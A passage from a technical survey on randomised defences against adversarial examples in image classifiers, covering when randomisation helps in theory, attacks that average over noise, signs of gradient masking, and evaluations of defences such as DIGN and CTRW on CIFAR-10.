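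Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also give a condition under which finite mixtures cannot help. In a family of two-class classifiers, each member has a region where it outputs 1. If the union and intersection of any two of these regions are also regions of members of the family, then no finite mixture of members has a lower adversarial risk than the lowest that a single member can achieve. The set of all classifiers meets this condition. So does the set of classifiers on a line that output 1 above some cut-off, since the union or intersection of two such regions is always one of the two. Classifiers whose regions are half-planes don't meet it, because two half-planes can intersect in a wedge.

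Neural networks of a fixed size need not meet it either. To apply the rule "both networks must answer 1", a defender has to run both, which doubles the computation for each prediction. For Gaussian noise on the weights, the defender would have to estimate the share of draws that answer 1, which can take hundreds of passes through the network for an input near the threshold. A single-draw prediction takes one pass. Randomness can therefore still be useful with two classes, because it allows a cheap classifier to recover part of the robustness of a more expensive one. (The theorem also compares classifiers that already exist. It does not show that training would find the deterministic one.)

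### Three classes: 1/3 against 1/2

With two classes, the single number $p(x)$ describes the whole label distribution, and the proof applies a threshold to it. With three classes, describing the distribution takes two numbers, and a single threshold is no longer enough.

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim found a simple case in which the result itself fails, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues analyse it. Three equally likely inputs, A, B and C, each of a different class, are at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. The attacker can move an input by up to 0.55. The midpoint of each side is 0.5 from the corners at its ends, so the attacker can move any two inputs to the same point. The attacker cannot do this with all three, because the centre of the triangle is 0.577 from every corner.

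A deterministic classifier must give one label at the midpoint between A and B. If it answers "A" there, the attacker can make it wrong on B, and if it answers anything else, the attacker can make it wrong on A. So it cannot be robust on both. The same is true of the other two pairs, so it can be robust on at most one of the three inputs. The best deterministic robust accuracy is therefore 1/3, which a classifier that always answers "A" achieves.

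In the disputed region where a perturbed input could have come from either A or B, a randomised classifier can output "A" or "B" with probability 1/2 each. It can treat the other two pairs the same way. Where only one input is within range, it outputs that input's label. The attacker can't reduce the probability of a correct answer below 1/2, so robust accuracy is 1/2, and clean accuracy is still 100%.

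No randomised classifier does better. Let $q_A$, $q_B$ and $q_C$ be the chances of a right answer on the three inputs under the worst attack. At the midpoint between A and B, the probabilities of the two labels cannot add to more than 1, so $q_A + q_B \le 1$. The other midpoints give $q_B + q_C \le 1$ and $q_A + q_C \le 1$. Adding the three inequalities gives $2(q_A + q_B + q_C) \le 3$, so the average chance is at most 1/2.

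This classifier is a mixture of six deterministic ones. Each ranks the three labels in a different order and, where two labels are in dispute, gives the one it ranks higher. Each is robust only on the input whose label it ranks first, so its risk is 2/3. At input A, the attacker can fool each of the four members that do not rank "A" first, but no single perturbation fools more than three of them. The gap is $4/6 - 3/6 = 1/6$, and the mixture's risk is $2/3 - 1/6 = 1/2$, as before. Voting would not help, because the six members split three to three at each midpoint, and any way of breaking the tie leaves one of the two inputs open to attack.

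### Whole and fractional packings

The three inequalities are an instance of a general rule. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, study any dataset with finitely many inputs and allow every possible classifier. Give each input $i$ a weight $\omega_i$, its share of the data, and let $q_i$ be the lowest chance of a right answer that an attacker can force on it. Whenever the attacker can move a group of inputs with different labels to one common point, the probabilities of those labels have to share a total of 1 at that point. So

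$$\sum_{i \in \text{group}} q_i \le 1 \quad \text{for every such group},$$

and robust accuracy is $\sum_i \omega_i q_i$.

A classifier can achieve any values that satisfy these limits. At each point, it gives each class a probability equal to the largest $q_i$ among the inputs of that class that the attacker could have moved there. The limits ensure that these probabilities add up to at most 1, and any remainder can go to an arbitrary class.

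For a deterministic classifier, each $q_i$ is 0 or 1, because the classifier either withstands every attack on an input or does not. Finding the best deterministic classifier is therefore a set packing problem, which means choosing the most valuable collection of inputs with at most one from any group. A randomised classifier can use any $q_i$ between 0 and 1, which makes the packing fractional. In the triangle, the best whole packing contains one of the three inputs, while the best fractional packing contains half of each.

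With two classes, fractions don't help, because every limit involves one input of class 0 and one of class 1. We take the best fractional packing, pick a random threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, and keep the class-0 inputs with $q_i > t$ and the class-1 inputs with $q_j > 1 - t$. If we kept both members of a conflicting pair, their values would add up to more than 1, which would violate the limit on that pair. So the result is always a whole packing. Each input is kept with probability $q_i$, so the average value of these whole packings equals that of the fractional one, and at least one of them is as good. This is the threshold proof in another form. It fails with a third class, because we can't assign "above $t$" and "above $1 - t$" to three labels so that every pair gets one of each.

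The advantage of randomising can be large. If each of $K$ classes has one input, the inputs are all equally far apart, and the attacker can move any two of them to the same point but never three, the best deterministic accuracy is $1/K$ and the best randomised accuracy is $1/2$. With ten classes, these are 10% and 50%. The difference approaches 50 percentage points as $K$ grows.

These results are for finite datasets and an attacker with a fixed limit. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, use a broader model that includes continuous data and attackers who incur a penalty for each move. In this model, a best randomised classifier exists for any number of classes, under mild conditions on the penalty. For two classes, they prove it is unique under further conditions on the data. They do not compare it with the best deterministic classifier.

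### What the data must look like

Say that two inputs conflict if they have different labels and the attacker can move them to a common point. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that randomising can lower the best possible adversarial risk only if the data contain at least one of three structures:

- a group of inputs in which every pair conflicts but which the attacker cannot bring together at one point, as in the triangle;
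- a ring of five or more inputs, odd in number, in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours;
- the reverse of such a ring, in which each input conflicts with all the others except its two neighbours.

A ring of five equally likely inputs shows how the second structure works. A deterministic classifier can be robust on at most two of them, because any three include a pair of neighbours, and neighbours cannot both be robust. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 40%. A randomised classifier can guarantee each of the five inputs a probability of 1/2 of being classified correctly under attack, which gives a robust accuracy of 50%.

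The structures are necessary for randomisation to help, but not sufficient, because the weight of each input matters too. If input A in the triangle made up 60% of the data and B and C 20% each, always answering "A" would be right 60% of the time under any attack, and no randomised classifier could do better. A computer can check for the structures in a reasonable time. Deciding whether the benefit of randomisation reaches a given size is much harder (co-NP-complete), so there is probably no fast general method for large datasets.

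The triangle case cannot occur under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which most image benchmarks use. The images an attacker can reach under this norm form a box, with one interval for each colour value. If every two intervals in a group overlap, they all share a point, so the same is true of boxes. Only the two kinds of ring remain possible. They can still produce a benefit close to 50 points, but the known examples are artificial datasets with many classes and dimensions.

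Nobody has shown that real image data meet any of the three conditions, and the 2025 paper includes no experiments. All three conditions require conflicting images. At the usual radius of 8/255, two images conflict only if they have different labels and no colour value differs by more than 16/255. Photographs of different things are rarely that similar. If a dataset has no conflicts, some deterministic classifier classifies every image in it correctly under any allowed attack. Adversarially trained networks fall far short of that on CIFAR-10, so if noise makes a network more robust there, the reason is more likely to be a limit on what such networks can represent or learn than conflicts between images.

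## Does the gain survive an attacker who averages over the noise?

A noisy network can do well in a test because the attacker doesn't know which noise it will draw, or because the attack averaged over too few draws to find a perturbation that fools the network on most of them. Averaging over more draws removes only the second effect, so we can use it to tell the two effects apart, although some networks need far more draws than anyone has tried.

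### One set of draws for the attack, another for the prediction

Däubener and Fischer study the averaged prediction. The attacker computes a perturbation $\delta$ on one set of draws and the classifier averages over another, so the decision boundaries at prediction time differ slightly from those the attacker used.

Suppose the scores are linear in the input. Let $m$ be the margin at prediction time, meaning the score of the right class minus the score of a wrong one, and let $g$ be its gradient. The margin falls fastest in the direction $-g$. If $\alpha$ is the angle between $\delta$ and that direction, the attack leaves a margin of

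$$m - \|g\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\alpha.$$

The prediction stays right exactly when this is positive for every wrong class. When $\cos\alpha$ is positive, that means

$$\frac{m}{\|g\|\cos\alpha} > \|\delta\|.$$

When $\cos\alpha$ is zero or negative, the perturbation doesn't lower the margin, however long it is. With $m = 1$ and $\|g\| = 2$, an attacker who knows the right direction needs a perturbation of length 0.5. An error of 60 degrees raises that length to 1, and an error of 84 degrees raises it to nearly 5.

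This condition tests whether one particular perturbation works, whereas the certificate of Cohen and colleagues covers every perturbation up to a given length. Däubener and Fischer also prove a version for curved scores, which adds a curvature term to the denominator. In their tests, that version guaranteed almost nothing for larger perturbations, while the linear condition matched the measured accuracy well for small ones.

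### What averaging buys the attacker

Let $g_1, \dots, g_K$ be the gradients on $K$ independent draws, $\mu$ their mean, and $V = \mathbb{E}\|g_k - \mu\|^2$ the gradient variance. The average of the $K$ gradients misses $\mu$ by

$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac1K\sum_k g_k - \mu\right\|^2 = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{j,k}\mathbb{E}\langle g_j-\mu,\; g_k-\mu\rangle = \frac{V}{K}.$$

The terms with $j \ne k$ are zero because the draws are independent, which leaves $K$ terms of size $V$. The attacker needs four times as many draws to halve the typical distance from $\mu$.

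In a space with many dimensions, random errors are nearly at right angles to $\mu$. The averaged gradient therefore has a squared length of about $\|\mu\|^2 + V/K$, and only the part along $\mu$ is useful. A single step of length $\|\delta\|$ against this average lowers the margin by about

$$\frac{\|\mu\|\,\|\delta\|}{\sqrt{1 + V/(K\|\mu\|^2)}}$$

on average. The table works this out for $\|\mu\| = 1$, $V = 9$ and a step of length 1.

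| Draws in the attack | $\cos\alpha$, one prediction draw | $\cos\alpha$, 100 prediction draws | Average fall in the margin, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

More attack draws bring the perturbation closer to the right direction, so the margin falls further. More prediction draws also reduce the angle, but they don't change how far the margin falls. The gradient of a single draw is about three times as long as that of the average of 100 draws, which offsets its worse angle. Däubener and Fischer prove that the expected value of $\|g\|\cos\alpha$ does not depend on the number of prediction draws, because the two sets of draws are independent.

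They also argue that an attacker can never fully cancel the effect of the noise, since $\cos\alpha$ stays below 1 as long as the prediction is random. Their own result weakens this argument. In the linear case, an attacker with unlimited draws lowers the average margin by exactly as much as they would for a deterministic classifier with the same mean scores. The remaining randomness only scatters the margin around that average, which corrects the prediction for some inputs and makes it wrong for others, as it did for the linear classifier in the first section.

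High gradient variance $V$ and a short mean gradient $\mu$ both help the defender, but a short $\mu$ helps more because it limits what a small perturbation can do even if the attacker averages over every possible draw. A large $V$ only increases the number of draws the attacker needs, with nine times the variance requiring nine times as many.

### The experiments

Däubener and Fischer compared pairs of networks with the same architecture but different amounts of randomness. The second network in each pair is more random. The attack took a single gradient step, averaged over 100 draws, with a limit on its $\ell_2$ norm.

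| Dataset and source of randomness | Robust accuracy, one prediction draw | Robust accuracy, 100 prediction draws |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, Bayesian network | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, infinite mixture | 44.7% | 48.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, input noise of variance 0.05 | 36.2% | 35.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, input noise of variance 0.1 | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout of 30% | 42.6% | 42.8% |
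| CIFAR-10, dropout of 60% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

The number of prediction draws changed robust accuracy by less than a point in every network except the infinite mixture (a network with random weights and a different training objective from the Bayesian one). With more draws, the infinite mixture's robust accuracy rose by 3.3 points, but its clean accuracy rose by 6.6, so a single draw was a poor classifier even without an attack.

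Accuracy fell when the attacker averaged over more noise draws, including under 100-step PGD. Däubener and Fischer randomised the last layer of an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network. Increasing the attacker's draws from one to ten raised the mean of $\cos\alpha$ from 0.20 to 0.27 and cut robust accuracy from 48.0% to 43.9%.

The more random network was more robust in all three pairs, as the theory predicts. But it also had the smaller mean gradient each time, so the experiment cannot show whether the randomness gives lasting protection or only forces the attacker to average over more draws of the noise. Part of the infinite mixture's lead arose because its probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that the usual loss gave little gradient, so an attack on the raw scores did better.

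### Lowering the variance instead of adding draws

An attacker can also look for a gradient with a smaller $V$. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* did this for a network that randomly transforms each image. Its attack averages the scores before computing the loss. The loss is the difference between the highest score for a wrong class and the score for the right class, which cannot saturate. The attack also gives more weight to gradients that pass through skip connections, and uses momentum so that each step draws on earlier gradients. The attacks with the lowest gradient variance were the strongest.

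On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, clean accuracy was 89.0%. An ordinary EOT attack lowered it to 70.8%, and the new attack lowered it to 6.3%. AutoAttack's standard mode with ten draws left 85.5%, and its mode for randomised models left 88.6%. According to the paper, one reason AutoAttack is weak here is that it usually stops working on an image after the first misclassification, which may be luck when the classifier is random. The new attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off.

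On CIFAR-10 the gap between attacks was smaller. The new attack left 29.9% accuracy, compared with 33.8% for ordinary EOT and 61.1% for AutoAttack's standard mode. A test that averages over the noise can therefore still greatly overestimate robustness, and the size of the error depends on the defence.

### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence is misleading the attack:

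- A single gradient step does more damage than many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradients does more damage than one with access.
- An attack with no size limit still fails on some images.
- Random sampling near an image finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger perturbation limit does not make the attack more successful.

They warn that the list, which Rakin and colleagues applied to Parametric Noise Injection, may not cover every case. It also makes sense to check whether a randomised classifier's accuracy is still falling at the largest number of noise draws tested.

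*DRIFT* (2025) puts random filters in front of a frozen classifier and trains them to have gradients that point in different directions. At a radius of 8/255, its accuracy under PGD fell by about 19 points when the attack went from 5 draws per step to 20. More than 6 of those points were lost between 10 and 20 draws, so accuracy was still falling at the largest number of draws tested.

### Noise followed by a bilateral filter

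Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, add Gaussian noise to the image and then smooth it repeatedly with a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour and so preserves edges. In their geometric theory, the noise moves an attacked image in a random direction, which helps if the misclassified region around it is thin. The filter pulls the image back towards the original, which helps if that region is far from the original. An attack therefore survives both steps only if the region is thick and close to the original.

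They first tested the idea on a small network without adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD was 1.0% with the filter alone, 25.5% with noise alone and 36.5% with both, so using both gained more than the sum of the separate gains. When the attack averaged over draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 12.0% with noise alone and 18.9% with both, so the filter still helped.

They then trained wide residual networks adversarially on CIFAR-10, with the noise and filter in place, and tested them with AutoAttack at radius 8/255.

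| Network | No noise or filter | Noise and filter, no averaging | Noise and filter, attack averages over draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4, 400 epochs | 58.3% | 67.2% | 62.4% |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | 61.6% | 69.6% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 64.4% | 73.1% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12, 3,000 epochs | 71.4% | 74.3% | 73.0% |

Averaging removed between a quarter and just over half of the gain, depending on the network. (The 71.4% comes from another group, which trained on three times as much synthetic data.)

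Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter also masks gradients. Their defence seemed especially strong against perturbations larger than those used in training, but this advantage disappeared under an attack they designed to get around the masking. The attack leaves out the noise and works on the filtered image. At the usual radius, the defence still improved accuracy by at least 5.5 points under every attack in this comparison, including that one.

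### DIGN: trained adapters on a frozen network

Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, report a much larger gain from similar ingredients. They start from a WRN-28-4 network that they trained adversarially with TRADES, and freeze all its weights. In front of each activation function they insert small adapters, one for each of the network's 3,600 channels. An adapter is a tiny network that takes one number $u$ and adds a learned correction to it:

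$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u + f_c(u)).$$

The corrections start at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly as before. Ye and colleagues then train only the adapters, which add about 6% to the parameter count, on attacked images with added Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.1$. After training, they add 50 passes of a bilateral filter. The classifier uses a single noise draw for each prediction.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, DIGN had a clean accuracy of 82.31% and a robust accuracy of 76.11% under AutoAttack. The original network had almost the same clean accuracy, 82.19%, but only 46.99% under AutoAttack. (These last two figures are for the best checkpoint of each training run, while the adapters start from the final one.)

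| Version | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters trained without noise | not given | 45.45% |
| Noise without adapters | not given | 39.04% |
| Noise, adapters and network trained together from scratch | 84.21% | 45.95% |
| DIGN without the filter | 82.97% | 69.99% |
| DIGN without the filter, noise off at prediction | 81.90% | 37.38% |
| DIGN | 82.31% | 76.11% |

Neither noise nor adapters helped alone, nor did training everything together. The adapted network was almost ten points less robust than the original when the noise was switched off at prediction. Parametric Noise Injection showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The adapters therefore did not make the deterministic network more robust, and the gain depends on drawing fresh noise.

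To look for an explanation, Ye and colleagues computed the gradient on 32 noise draws for each of 100 images, without the filter, and compared every pair. The mean cosine similarity was 0.43 for noise alone and 0.51 for the network trained from scratch, but only 0.00095 for DIGN. To a first approximation, a perturbation that raises DIGN's loss on one draw therefore does almost nothing to raise it on another. The training objective does not directly penalise similarity between gradients.

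### Thirty draws or a thousand

Without the filter, DIGN becomes less robust as the attacker averages over more draws. Its accuracy under PGD was 74.90% with 5 draws per step, 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30, and it was still falling at that point. With the filter, accuracy fell from 80.49% at 5 draws to 79.67% at 30, which Ye and colleagues interpret as greater stability.

They do not estimate how many draws would be enough, but their cosines allow a rough calculation. (The estimate that follows is not theirs.) The expected inner product of two independent gradients is $\|\mu\|^2$. If every gradient has the same length $G$, the mean cosine is $\|\mu\|^2/G^2$, so $\|\mu\|^2 = 0.00095\,G^2$ and $V$ is almost exactly $G^2$. The sampling error $V/K$ then shrinks to the size of the signal $\|\mu\|^2$ at

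$$K = \frac{V}{\|\mu\|^2} \approx \frac{1}{0.00095} \approx 1{,}000.$$

At 30 draws, the error is still about 35 times the signal. If both are spread evenly over the coordinates, about 57% of the signs that PGD follows are right, compared with 84% at 1,000 draws and 50% for guessing.

This probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. Twenty steps with 30 draws each use 600 gradients in total, and small steps also average out some of the noise, as Gao and colleagues found. The cosines also describe the unfiltered network, and the gradients may agree more at other points along the attack's path.

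Real protection would also produce nearly unrelated gradients. If the gradients have equal lengths, $\|\mu\|$ is only about 3% of $G$, so a shared perturbation could exploit very little of each draw's sensitivity. But cosines don't measure length. If training had made the individual gradients 30 times longer and left $\mu$ unchanged, the cosine would be just as small, and an attacker with enough draws would do as well as before. The gradient near an image also can't rule out an effective shared perturbation farther from that image.

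Ye and colleagues support their result with two attacks that do not need an exact gradient through the whole system. The score-only Square attack, with up to 5,000 queries per image and 20 predictions averaged for each query, left accuracy at 75.69%. The other attack, adapted from Stalder and colleagues, switches the noise off while computing the perturbation and uses a substitute gradient that ignores the filter. It left accuracy at 75.81%. Ye and colleagues count the closeness of both figures to the AutoAttack result in favour of the defence.

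The agreement is real evidence for the defence, since an attack that avoids the noisy gradients might have broken it. But both figures are nearly four points lower than the 79.57% that remained under 20-step PGD with exact gradients and 20 draws. An attack without gradients did more damage than one with them, which is the second sign on the list by Athalye and colleagues. More surprisingly, an attack that ignored the noise did more damage than one that averaged over it. PGD was clearly not finding the best perturbations, and the curve with the filter on may be flat partly because the filter made the gradient less useful.

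None of this shows how low the true accuracy is. Square has its own problems with random scores, and 20 predictions per query may be too few. The AutoAttack figure comes from its mode for randomised models, which barely lowered the accuracy of the Imagenette defence. That figure may also look lower than the PGD figures partly because AutoAttack counts failures as it runs, whereas Ye and colleagues fix the PGD perturbation and then measure accuracy over 16 fresh draws of the noise.

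### Comparison with deterministic networks

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the best-known ranking of robust classifiers, does not answer this question because it excludes randomised models by requiring a fully deterministic forward pass. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can improve robustness, but give three reasons for the rule: averaging over the noise (EOT) is not always a sufficient attack, noisy gradients weaken standard attacks, and a classifier whose answer changes between runs needs a different definition of robust accuracy. They say they will lift the restriction if a reliable standard test appears.

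The top deterministic network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is a very large network, WRN-94-16, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy for a deterministic vision transformer, a result that is not on the leaderboard.

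Stalder and colleagues' best network beats the leaderboard's top entry by 0.6 points when the attack does not average over draws of the noise, but trails it by 0.7 points when the attack does. Training the network took only about 35% as much computation, so noise and filtering may still be an efficient way to get nearly the same robustness.

DIGN's 75.69% under Square is 2.0 points above the leaderboard's best and 0.7 points above the vision transformer, but its clean accuracy is more than 11 points lower than either. Its network has only 6.2 million parameters and used no extra images, so even a somewhat lower figure would be impressive for its size. Such figures can fall under further testing. On the leaderboard, one deterministic network with an unusual component, a neural differential equation, fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when the evaluation added perturbations made on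 the network it was based on. Ye and colleagues do not report that test for DIGN, although the frozen network inside it is an obvious place to make such perturbations.

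## How the balance between accuracy and robustness is set

DIGN is more than 11 points less accurate on clean images than the best deterministic networks, so the price of a defence matters as well as its benefit. The adversarial risk splits into two parts:

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}} = R + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\Pr_\eta\left(h(x+\delta;\eta)\ne y\right) - \Pr_\eta\left(h(x;\eta)\ne y\right)\right].$$

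The adversarial risk is the sum of the risk on unaltered inputs and the extra risk from perturbations, which is never negative because the attacker may choose $\delta = 0$. A defence can lower the total by reducing either part, but adjusting most controls lowers one and raises the other.

### TRADES

For deterministic classifiers, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) calls the second part the boundary error. It is the share of inputs that are classified correctly but lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. With a randomised classifier, one input can add to both parts. In the linear example with $\sigma = 1$ and a limit of 0.5, the input adds 0.079 to the clean risk and 0.185 to the extra risk.

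Zhang and colleagues show with a small example that the two parts can conflict. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in stripes of width $\epsilon$ with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker who can move inputs by $\epsilon$ can make it wrong everywhere. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong half the time with or without an attacker, so its adversarial risk is lower, at 1/2 instead of 1.

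Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell(f(x),y) + \beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\left(f(x), f(x+\delta)\right)\right],$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are, usually by the KL divergence. The second term does not involve the label. It only asks the network to give the same answer on both images, right or wrong. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance, as these results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show (20-step PGD, $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.031).

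| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8 points |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 51.9 points |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3 points |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% | 32.7 points |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1 points |

As robustness increases, each further gain requires a much larger loss of clean accuracy. Between the first two rows, robust accuracy rises by 6.4 points for each point of clean accuracy lost, but between the last two it rises by only 0.3. On the much easier MNIST digits, the same increase in $\beta$ reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

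In a randomised classifier, the two outputs that $D$ compares can use the same noise draw or different draws. Jin and colleagues use the same draw for both. Ye and colleagues use different draws, with $\beta = 5$, and generate the attack against an average of four noisy predictions on the clean image. With different draws, the second term is positive even without an attack, because two draws seldom give identical outputs. Raising $\beta$ then also pushes the network towards giving the same output whatever the noise.

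### The noise scale

The linear classifier shows the effect of $\sigma$ alone, because its mean weights stay fixed while the noise changes. The table gives the probability that a single draw is right when the attacker uses the best perturbation.

| $\sigma$ | Unaltered input | Limit 0.5 | Limit 1.5 | Gap at limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no noise) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.897 | 0.00003 | 0.101 |
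| 1 | 0.921 | 0.736 | 0.023 | 0.185 |
| 2 | 0.760 | 0.624 | 0.159 | 0.136 |

Noise helps only in the column where the noise-free classifier already fails. Raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 2 narrows the gap between accuracy with and without the attack by a quarter at the limit of 0.5, but it lowers both accuracies.

Whether noise improves robust accuracy overall depends on how many inputs it helps and how many it hurts. This classifier's output depends only on an input's direction, so a limit of 1.5 at $(1,1)$ is equivalent to a limit of 0.5 at $(1/3, 1/3)$. Suppose that a share $q$ of the data sits at $(1/3, 1/3)$ and the rest at $(1,1)$, with mirror images of both for the label −1. Under a limit of 0.5, the noise-free classifier has a robust accuracy of $1-q$. Noise with $\sigma = 2$ improves on this only if $q$ is above 70%, and noise with $\sigma = 1$ only if $q$ is above 92%.

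By then the noise-free classifier is so poor that tossing a coin would be better. In fact no noise scale beats both the noise-free classifier and the coin on these data. To beat the noise-free classifier, the noise has to rescue more near inputs than it loses far ones, which requires more than half of the inputs to be near. To beat the coin, more than half have to be far. (This is not a general law. The two mirror-image lines in the four-point example did better than any single line, because different perturbations fooled them.)

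Training can change the balance between accuracy and robustness by fitting the weights to the noise. In an early test on CIFAR-10, *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) added Gaussian noise to every weight of a network trained without noise and found no significant gain in robustness at any noise scale. More noise only lowered accuracy under attack.

With training, an intermediate noise scale can work best. For DIGN without its filter, $\sigma = 0.1$ gave the highest accuracy under PGD of the values Ye and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used 0.2 for Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are twice as wide and high. They suggest that weaker noise leaves the inputs too similar, while stronger noise makes them too hard to recognise.

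A single noise scale may not suit every image either. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) adjusts the amount of noise added to each image before a diffusion model removes it. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 3.58 points higher than DiffPure's, with no loss of robust accuracy under PGD with averaged gradients. No single noise scale gave as good a balance in the linear example, where any change in $\sigma$ that raised accuracy on one kind of input lowered it on the other.

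The defence in *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) uses a statistical test to decide whether to denoise each batch of images. The test compares the batch with clean images, and a batch that looks clean goes straight to the classifier. This raised clean accuracy from 85.1% to 94.2%, but lowered robust accuracy at radius 8/255 from 71.8% to 67.5%. The defence's Gaussian noise has a modest effect, as leaving it out lowered robust accuracy by another 2.2 points.

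### Loss weights, the regularisation term and the number of draws

When the noise scale $\sigma$ is learned during training, the designer controls it only indirectly. Under an entropy reward of weight $\lambda$, $\sigma$ grows with the square root of $\lambda$, so doubling the noise requires four times the weight. The noise scale also depends on the curvature of the loss, which changes with the network and the attack, so the same $\lambda$ can produce different amounts of noise in two training runs.

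The weights on the clean and adversarial losses move the decision boundary, as $\beta$ does in TRADES, and also influence how much noise survives training. Parametric Noise Injection weights the two losses equally, and its noise nearly vanished when training used only clean images. Changing the loss weights can therefore alter robustness through the noise as well as through the network's own weights, and these two effects cannot be separated in a comparison that does not report the final $\sigma$.

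Averaging over more draws at prediction time has much the same effect as reducing the noise scale. For the linear classifier the effect is identical, because averaging the scores of $n$ draws is the same as using the average of their weights, which is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Four draws at $\sigma = 2$ therefore give the row for $\sigma = 1$ in the table above, and sixteen give the row for $\sigma = 0.5$. A defender who adds noise for protection and then averages over many draws to recover clean accuracy raises the effective noise and then lowers it again. In a deep network the two steps do not cancel completely, because averaging can produce a function that no single set of weights gives. But averaging takes more computation, and it improved robust accuracy by less than a percentage point in most of the tests by Däubener and Fischer.

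### Constrained Trainable Random Weights

Setting limits on $\sigma$ is more direct. Ma, Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, let training choose the noise but keep its total within bounds. Their method, Constrained Trainable Random Weights (CTRW), adds a layer that multiplies each incoming value by its own random weight,

$$W_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\delta_i, \qquad \delta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

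and learns $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ together with the rest of the network. The constraint is $A \le \sum_i\sigma_i \le B$.

The lower bound $A$ is there to make the gradients on different draws point in different directions. Backpropagation through the layer multiplies the gradient by the same random weights. If two draws lead to similar outputs, the gradients arriving from the later layers are similar too, so most of the difference between the final gradients has to come from the weights themselves. For many independent weights with equal mean $\mu$ and scale $\sigma$, the cosine similarity between two draws is about

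$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

This simplified formula, which is not the one in the paper, gives 0.5 when $\sigma = \mu$ and 0.1 when $\sigma = 3\mu$. The upper bound $B$ protects clean accuracy. It is derived by tracing the effect of the random weights through the later layers to the output and requiring that two draws of the weights give nearly the same scores.

The formal guarantees behind both bounds are weak. The lower bound is meant to keep the similarity below a small threshold with probability at least $\Phi(\alpha)$. Because $\alpha$ is negative, this guaranteed minimum is always below one half. The settings in the experiments correspond to about 0.4996 for the lower bound and 0.503 for the upper one. When Ma and colleagues sampled pairs of draws from the trained layer, the similarity was below the threshold in 46% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 41% on CIFAR-100, both less than the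 intended minimum of about 49.96%. The bound still had a large effect, since without it no pair fell below the threshold, and the lowest similarity in the CIFAR-10 sample was 0.78.

In the experiments $A$ is 1,000 and $B$ about 2,400. Training repeats four steps:

1. Attack a batch of images with ten-step PGD, using one noise draw throughout.
2. Draw new noise.
3. Update the network, including $\mu$ and $\sigma$, to lower the loss on the attacked images under the new noise.
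4. If the total of the $\sigma_i$ has fallen below $A$, raise them.

The published algorithm enforces only the lower bound. That is probably enough, since minimising the loss tends to reduce the noise anyway. When Ma and colleagues removed the constraint, most of the $\sigma_i$ fell almost to zero.

This loop trains against a weaker attacker than the one in $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$. It makes each perturbation for one draw and measures the loss on another, whereas the adversarial objective uses the perturbation with the highest average loss over all draws. CTRW's objective is therefore never larger than the adversarial objective and can be much smaller.

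The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 look excellent.

| Network | Clean accuracy | One gradient step (FGSM) | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random weights | 81.84% | 56.70% | 52.16% | 47.69% |
| Random weights, no bounds | 83.64% | 58.93% | 54.59% | 54.99% |
| $\sigma$ fixed at the lower bound | 82.62% | 65.18% | 67.75% | 72.03% |
| CTRW | 83.69% | 66.49% | 69.48% | 73.56% |

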